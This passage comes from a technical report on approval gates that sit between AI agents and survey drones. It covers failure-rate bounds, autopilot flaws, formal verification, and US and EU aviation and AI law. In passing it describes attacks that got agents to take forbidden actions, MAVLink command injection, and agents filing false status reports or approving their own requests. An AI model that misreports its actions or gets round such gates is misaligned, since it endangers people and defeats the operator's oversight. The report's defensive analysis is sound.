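The log should therefore record separately what the agent reported, what the gate decided, what the autopilot acknowledged and what the telemetry showed. An entry that reads "approved, sent, completed" is weak evidence that the command was carried out if "completed" came from the agent.

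A false report can also mislead the operator at the next approval. For example, the agent might wrongly report that one drone has landed and request takeoff for another through the same airspace. An operator who relies on that report could approve a takeoff that causes a collision. The gate should read the first drone's height and motor status from telemetry, and hold the second drone if those readings are missing.

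### What zero failures prove

If a safeguard fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, 3 ÷ n is a good approximation. The table applies the formula to some of DroneServer's results:

| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as | Example |
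|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | Uses of the radio kill switch on real aircraft |
| 5 | 45% | Refusals by the fence during real flights |
| 62 | 4.7% | Simulated trials in which a model tried to cross the fence |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | What a bound of 1 in 1,000 would take |

A single failure raises the last number to about 4,700. A repair resets the count, because the clean trials belong to the old version.

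Even these bounds are optimistic, because the formula assumes that each trial is a random draw from the conditions the gate will face in use. All 62 fence trials used the same distant target, and the check that refused it is deterministic, so the trials after the first few refusals added little evidence about the fence. They are better evidence of how much the commands that models send can vary.

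Trials are more useful when they test different inputs. A tester could try a target one meter outside the fence, an altitude in the wrong frame of reference, an approval that expired a second ago, an approval for another drone, or two simultaneous requests that use the same approval. DroneServer's checks take 0.12 milliseconds, so 3,000 calls take less than half a second, while flying the 3.5-minute survey 3,000 times in a real-time simulation would take 175 hours. Testers can therefore check the gate's decisions on millions of generated cases and use complete flights to test whether the parts work together.

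Random testing can't show that a gate will withstand an adversary who adapts, however many trials are run. A gate might fail on only one message in a billion, which random testing would almost never find, but an attacker who finds that message can send it every time.

Paying people to attack the gate is a better test. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a live trial of an authorization check for AI agents, with a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, attackers persuaded the model to take the forbidden action 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts. That result puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 0.34% for attackers like these, though more skilled attackers might do better. The trial didn't involve drones, but a similar contest on a simulated aircraft would be cheap and safe.

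### Faults in the autopilot below the gate

A gate can make the right decision and the autopilot can still do the wrong thing. *Mission (Im)Possible* describes a search for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, in which language models read the code, proposed flaws and tested them in simulation. They proposed 428. The researchers set aside 235 that needed real hardware, such as a camera or winch, and eventually confirmed 105 previously unknown flaws. Several bear directly on approval:

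| Flaw | What to test |
|---|---|
| PX4 can acknowledge a pause and switch to Hold mode while still flying to the next waypoint | Whether the aircraft stops, not just whether its mode changes |
| PX4 doesn't reliably recheck a loaded mission when someone adds a no-fly zone | Whether the gate compares the stored route with the new zone |
| PX4 accepts a home position inside a no-fly zone, and a return then flies there | Whether the gate checks a new home position before accepting it |
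| PX4 drops the "force" value from a disarm item in a mission | Whether the vehicle carries out the command that the operator saw |
| ArduPilot obeys a debugging command addressed to a different component | Whether the gate blocks the command whatever its address |

The pause flaw is the most worrying for the recovery property. The autopilot receives and acknowledges the command, which satisfies the property as written, but the aircraft keeps flying. A test of recovery therefore has to end by measuring the aircraft's position.

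People also change the state of the system. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) treats a drone flight as a combination of the application's state and PX4's mode, with a human operator who can switch to manual control at any point. Gate tests should therefore include a case where the operator takes manual control while a request is waiting and then presses "approve". The gate should not send the old command.

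### SINT's invariants and its test record

SINT's developers call their project "formally specified". The SINT Protocol README models each request as a machine with 12 states and lists six invariants, which are statements that should always be true. Three of them concern the gateway:

- **No bypass:** a physical action can happen only after the policy check.
- **Universal emergency stop:** a stop ends any unfinished request.
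- **Log first:** no request counts as completed without a log entry.

The same README lists 815 passing tests, including 152 for the policy gateway and 15 for the MAVLink bridge. The SINT Protocol preprint, from May 2026, states that the project has had no tests on real robots and no mechanized formal verification, meaning that no proof checker has confirmed that the code obeys the invariants. The invariants are a useful specification, but so far the evidence that the code obeys them comes from ordinary software testing.

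The invariants are also weaker for a drone than they sound. The emergency stop moves a request to a state called "rolled back", but it cannot undo a takeoff. In the listed order of states, the physical action comes before the final log entry, so a drone could move and leave its request permanently unfinished in the log. SINT also lets requests continue when its rate limiter fails, which is a deliberate exception to condition 4. None of the six invariants requires an approval to match the exact command or to work only once, so anyone who adopts SINT for aircraft should add both requirements and test them at the vehicle.

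### What model checking can add

A model checker determines whether a property holds in every state of a formal specification, as *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) explains. To check a gate, a designer describes it as a small machine with states such as "waiting", "approved", "used" and "expired". The tool tries every order of events, including ones a tester might not think of. If a last-moment change to the plan breaks the approval property, for example, the tool prints the steps that led to the violation.

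The main limit on model checking is the number of states. If each drone's request can be in any of six states, 20 independent drones have 6²⁰ combinations, or nearly four quadrillion. Designers might therefore model two drones instead of 20 and reduce a route to "same as approved" or "different". *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory* (2017) describes a multicopter's behavior on the ground and in the air with only 27 states and 63 transitions, which a model checker can search easily.

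*PAVE-MAVLink* (Wray and Wang, 2025) applies model checking to the link that carries commands to the drone. A language model wrote the formal models, and the established tools nuXmv and ProVerif searched them for attacks. Without cryptographic protection, an attacker could inject commands into MAVLink 2, which Wray and Wang confirmed in simulation and by radio on real drones. Encrypting the link with the ChaCha20 cipher removed the attack in both the models and the tests. This is good evidence for protecting the link against outsiders, but an agent whose software holds the key doesn't need to inject commands. The result also doesn't address human approval.

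Formal work on arming is scarce. The closest example is a rule about parachutes in *Enforcing MAVLink Safety & Security Properties Via Refined Multiparty Session Types* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). Its system, DATUM, checks messages between a ground station and a vehicle. The paper describes a parachute command as safe only if the motors are armed, the aircraft isn't climbing or in either of two acrobatic modes, and its altitude is above a set minimum. A similar rule could let an arming command through only if it has a valid approval.

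The parachute rule also shows how a formal property can be wrong. The text requires an altitude above the minimum, but the printed formula requires an altitude at or below it. Software that enforced the formula perfectly would allow the parachute only when the drone was too low. Somebody has to try each formal rule on a few concrete cases before trusting a proof about it.

DATUM's main case is closer to plan approval. ArduPilot once accepted fewer mission items than the ground station had declared, because items from a failed upload were still in memory. Midway through the flight, the aircraft began to follow an old plan. *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor to DATUM called Platum, which generates a small C program that rejects such uploads. In simulation, passing a message through the whole test setup took about 13 microseconds.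 Platum so far covers only mission uploads, and its developers have not yet proved that the generated program matches its specification.

### Proofs about the gate's decision

Some developers have proved properties of approval checks for office and customer-service agents. Sankar and colleagues wrote their check in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that its decision procedure matches the written policy for every possible history. Each approval covers one exact call in one state of the system and can be used only once. The approval check also records a call before running it, so an agent can't repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown. This would help when the acknowledgement of an arming command is lost.

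The proof assumes that the facts given to the checker are correct and that every consequential call passes through it. The second assumption is condition 1, which a proof about the checker can't establish, so the system's design has to ensure it. For example, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a design that isolates unverified software, including the network code, from the flight controller so that an attacker can't tamper with the monitor.

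In one benchmark, five language models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. In another, the checker cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. The attacks that still succeeded presumably used calls that the policy allowed. The success rate of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because that test gave the agents no permission to change anything. A gate's test set therefore needs ordinary surveys that should go through, as well as attacks.

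*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that an agent can't remove an approval requirement by passing a task to a helper. Its rule combines the requirements along the delegation chain with a logical "or", so an action needs approval if any agent in the chain needs approval for it.

A seemingly harmless change can break a gate that was once correct, as Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) show in *Agenra*. Suppose a gate holds two single-use permissions, the first to arm drone B and the second to arm drone A, and uses the first one that fits. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either drone. If the agent arms A first, that uses up the widened permission, and B can't take off. Worse, the agent can now arm A twice, once with each permission. The paper's checker certified all 21 revisions in the test set that kept existing tasks working, and none of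 the 30 that broke one.

Agenra's proofs also cover approvals, but the software checks only that an approval exists and has not been used, not whether the reviewer judged well. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time, and they exclude the ordinary Python code that translates requests for the proven core. On a drone, the equivalent code would decode MAVLink messages. If it confused height above the launch point with height above sea level, the core would approve the wrong altitude even though its proofs were valid, so this code deserves the most thorough conventional testing.

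## What do aviation and AI rules require?

US and EU rules for small drones make a person or organization responsible for the whole flight, and they generally require someone who can intervene in it. They don't require a person to approve particular commands, such as arming or takeoff. An approval gate can help people meet their duties under these rules, but it can't replace those duties.

Legislators wrote most of these rules for people who fly a drone themselves or watch an autopilot do it. The rules on AI in aviation are still drafts, so applying the existing duties to an AI agent takes some interpretation.

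### The US pilot's responsibility under Part 107

In the United States, the survey would fall under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rule for drones under 55 pounds. Every flight needs a remote pilot in command, who holds an FAA certificate, is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The pilot must assess the site before takeoff, including the risk to people nearby. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the pilot or a network of observers must keep the drone in view throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants a waiver.

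The FAA's advisory circular on Part 107 permits automated flight as long as the pilot can change the route or altitude, or order the drone to land immediately. A pilot may therefore comply without ever receiving an approval request, by watching the drone and staying ready to take over. Someone who approves the agent's plan and then goes indoors breaks the rule, even if they read the plan carefully.

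Section 107.35 bars anyone from acting as remote pilot for more than one drone at a time, and the circular adds that automation doesn't change this. The FAA can waive the limit and has done so for drone light shows. Without a waiver, one pilot could not lawfully supervise 20 survey drones, even with enough time to judge every request.

Any person who manipulates the flight controls must also hold a certificate or be directly supervised by a certified pilot who can take over immediately. An AI agent isn't a person and can't hold a certificate. Whether clicking "approve" counts as manipulating the controls is open to interpretation. The simplest way to avoid the question is to make the remote pilot the approver.

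### What Part 108 would change

In August 2025, the FAA proposed a separate rule, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* lists agriculture and aerial surveying among the uses the rule would cover. The FAA missed Congress's December 7, 2026 deadline for the final rule, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The rule was still under federal review on December 8, so its details may change.

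According to AirData's *Part 108*, the main difference is that Part 107 is for individual remote pilots and Part 108 is for organizations. The proposal would replace the remote pilot with two main roles: an operations supervisor, responsible for the operation as a whole, and flight coordinators, who would oversee individual flights. Neither would need a pilot certificate. The aircraft would largely fly themselves, and the coordinator would step in when necessary, which is closer to management by exception than to approving each command.

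Some of the proposed safeguards guard against the same dangers as an approval to arm. Flights would have to start from designated locations with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. That would keep strangers away from the propellers, but it wouldn't protect a technician changing a battery inside the controlled area.

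The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would, under certain conditions, require crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones operating under it, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). An approval screen that relies on those broadcasts to show traffic would omit these aircraft, so the approver might not see a collision risk. The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026.

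### The European risk assessment

EU drone rules classify whole flights by risk, rather than individual commands as an approval gate does. The "open" category covers low flights within the pilot's sight, which need no authorization. The "specific" category covers riskier flights, which usually need authorization. The "certified" category covers the riskiest flights, such as those carrying passengers.

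If the operator ran the survey from an office, out of sight of the drone, the flight would normally fall into the specific category. The operator could then assess the risk with the specific operations risk assessment (SORA). *Regular update of the AMC & GM*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), set out how the agency planned to add version 2.5 of SORA to its guidance.

For the survey, the main steps would look like this:

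1. **Ground risk.** A drone less than 1 meter across and no faster than 25 meters per second, over land with fewer than 50 people per square kilometer, starts in ground risk class 3.
2. **Air risk.** Low flight in uncontrolled airspace over the countryside normally gives air risk class b, the second lowest of four.
3. **Assurance level.** Together these give level II on a scale from I to VI.
4. **Safety objectives.** The level determines how much evidence the operator needs for 17 objectives, such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error.
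5. **Containment.** The operator shows that the drone will not stray from its planned area over places where it would endanger more people.

None of these steps requires a person to approve the arming command. At level II, many objectives are optional or need only the operator's own declaration. One objective is that the people involved can use the controls and displays properly, and a tested approval screen could be evidence of that. A fence that the agent can't change would be better evidence of containment.

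Under EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-UAS*, the national authority assesses the safety case, may accept a SORA submission in whole or in part, and issues the authorization. It could make human approval a condition of one operator's authorization even though no general rule requires it.

An AI agent cannot be a drone's remote pilot in the EU. The EU's basic aviation law, Regulation 2018/1139, defines a remote pilot as a natural person who operates the controls or, when the drone flies automatically, monitors its course and remains able to intervene at any time. A person who only approves the agent's commands doesn't meet that definition.

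### EASA's draft guidance on AI

In June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI and took comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The draft guidance is not binding, but it is the clearest sign of what a European regulator may require of a language model that directs aircraft.

Ramos Silva and Burke report that the draft treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because its user can't control how the developer designed it. EASA would allow such a model only at development assurance level D or below, and only if it does not contribute to any hazard worse than a slight reduction in safety. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for functions with no effect on safety, and D is the lowest that carries any requirements.

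A language model that could arm a drone while someone was changing the battery would contribute to a much worse hazard. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that the safety case for a working system would have to rest on a monitor and a stop control beneath the model, both developed to an adequate standard, and not on the model itself. An approval gate that the safety case relies on would also have to be developed to an adequate standard. It is uncertain how strictly EASA would apply levels designed for certified aircraft to a 2-kilogram drone.

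EASA also describes an "operational oversight system" that would monitor the AI, constrain or override it, and alert the operator. It would be independent of the AI in function and technology, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both systems. DroneServer does only part of what EASA describes, because it constrains the model but doesn't alert anyone.

**Supervising several drones.** EASA's levels of automation depend on how much authority the AI has. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes the main levels, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft, explains how level 3 divides into two. The examples below apply them to the survey:

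| Level | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes every decision | The agent suggests a route, and the operator uploads it and starts the flight |
| 2 | Oversees automatic actions and can override them at any time | The agent flies an approved route while the operator watches |
| 3A | Intervenes from a distance when alerted | One supervisor responds to alerts from a fleet |
| 3B | None during the flight | A drone takes off from a dock and surveys the field with no supervisor |

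EASA illustrates level 3A with an operator who supervises a fleet of unmanned aircraft. A supervisor who approves 20 plans but can't watch all 20 flights is probably working at this level too. Approving the plans wouldn't lower the system to level 2, because the agents act with little supervision once the drones are airborne.

The supervisor would then depend on alerts from the oversight system, because a stalled agent sends no approval requests. EASA cautions in the paper for Asia-Pacific authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions and who remains responsible under advanced automation, but it does not answer the second question.

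EASA's first formal proposal for AI rules, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet responded to the public comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

### The missing technical standard

To prove that an AI component is safe enough for an aircraft, a developer would normally use an industry standard. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly developing the first one for machine learning in aviation, ED-324, also called ARP6983. In August 2025, they expected to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

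Even if published on time, the standard would help little with a language model. Ramos Silva and Burke note that the first issue covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), and only models that don't change in service. That might suit a camera system that recognizes people under the drone. But general-purpose language models learn mainly by predicting text, and developers usually refine them with reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

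The gate itself is ordinary software with fixed rules, so its developers can use established methods for safety-critical code and don't need a new kind of standard.

### Does an approval gate satisfy Article 14 of the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article doesn't apply directly to most drones, and an approval gate would meet only part of it if it did. A company would therefore have weak grounds for advertising a gate as compliance with Article 14.

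The act applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever the providers are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But under Article 2(2), only a few provisions apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 14 isn't one of those provisions. Section B covers the design, production and marketing of unmanned aircraft and the equipment to control them remotely.

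Article 14 affects these products through aviation law instead. Under Article 108, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists this as one purpose of the agency's rulemaking. Until the new rules exist, the human oversight requirement for drones is mainly something regulators must consider when writing them.

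The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation law in July 2026. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the regulation was to enter into force on July 27. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial commentary, describes the aviation change as a technical correction. If so, the indirect arrangement for drones remains in place.

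The amendment matters more for some ground vehicles. According to the same commentary, the Commission must now write the high-risk requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, with an intended date of August 2, 2028. A wheeled robot that counts as machinery would then be subject to an oversight requirement similar to Article 14.

How the law classifies the agent's own software is less clear. The aviation law's definition of remote-control equipment includes ground-based software that is necessary for safe operation. An approval gate may fit that definition, but a general-purpose chat program that happens to control a drone might not. Even then, Article 14 would apply to the chat program only if it counted as high-risk for some other reason.

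Suppose that Article 14 did apply to the survey. It lists five things that the system must enable the overseer to do, and a gate helps with some more than others:

| The overseer must be able to | What the gate provides | What else the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice problems | The plan and current telemetry | Training, and monitoring between requests |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Very little | Training and a manageable number of requests |
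| Interpret the output correctly | A route on a map, with the height and its reference point | Time to read it |
| Reject, override or reverse the output | Refusal before the drone moves | A way to change the flight after approval |
| Intervene or stop the system in a safe state | Nothing once the flight has started | A direct control for holding, returning or landing |

The last row shows the biggest gap, because cutting a drone's motors in flight doesn't put it in a safe state. The SINT Protocol preprint presents the software as supporting evidence for the stop requirement and several other articles, but doesn't claim that it complies with them.

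Article 14 requires something similar to an approval gate only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. The EU's legislators could therefore have required approval before action for high-risk AI in general, but they chose not to.

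### Who is responsible if the agent arms the drone?

Suppose that the operator clicks "approve", the agent arms the survey drone, and a propeller cuts a technician who was still fitting the camera.

In the US, Part 107 makes the remote pilot in command responsible for the flight, even if a colleague in an office approved the command. The pilot must make sure the launch area is safe, and the agent's request doesn't shift that duty to the agent or its developer. The FAA could fine the pilot or suspend their certificate. It is unsettled whether the colleague would also break the rule by manipulating the controls without a certificate or proper supervision.

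The answer is less clear if the agent approved its own request. The pilot was still in command, but may not have known that the drone could arm. An investigator would probably ask why the pilot let anyone near the propellers while an agent had access to the arming command.

In the specific category of European drone rules, responsibility starts with the legal operator, often a company. The operator must designate a remote pilot for each flight. For an autonomous operation, in which no pilot can intervene, it must allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks through its written procedures. Those procedures can give the person who clicks "approve" a defined duty to check the launch area. If they tell that person only to click the button, the operator has left the check unassigned, and the authority can suspend or withdraw the operator's authorization.

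| Question | United States, Part 107 | EU, specific category | How certain is the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the flight? | The remote pilot in command | The operator, and the remote pilot for conducting the flight | Settled |
| Can the agent be the pilot? | No | No | Settled |
| Does a click by someone else transfer the pilot's duty? | No | No, unless the duty was already theirs | Settled in the US; in the EU it depends on the procedures |
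| Is the person who clicks acting as a pilot? | Possibly | Only if they also monitor the flight and can intervene | Interpretation |
| Who compensates the technician? | Depends on state law | Depends largely on national law | Decided case by case |

Compensation is separate from aviation penalties. A court could find that the pilot was careless, that the employer trained them badly, or that the gate was defective because it displayed "check battery" when the agent had requested arming. A new EU product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a drone containing a defective gate could therefore be liable under the directive, even if the volunteer who published the same code for free would not be.
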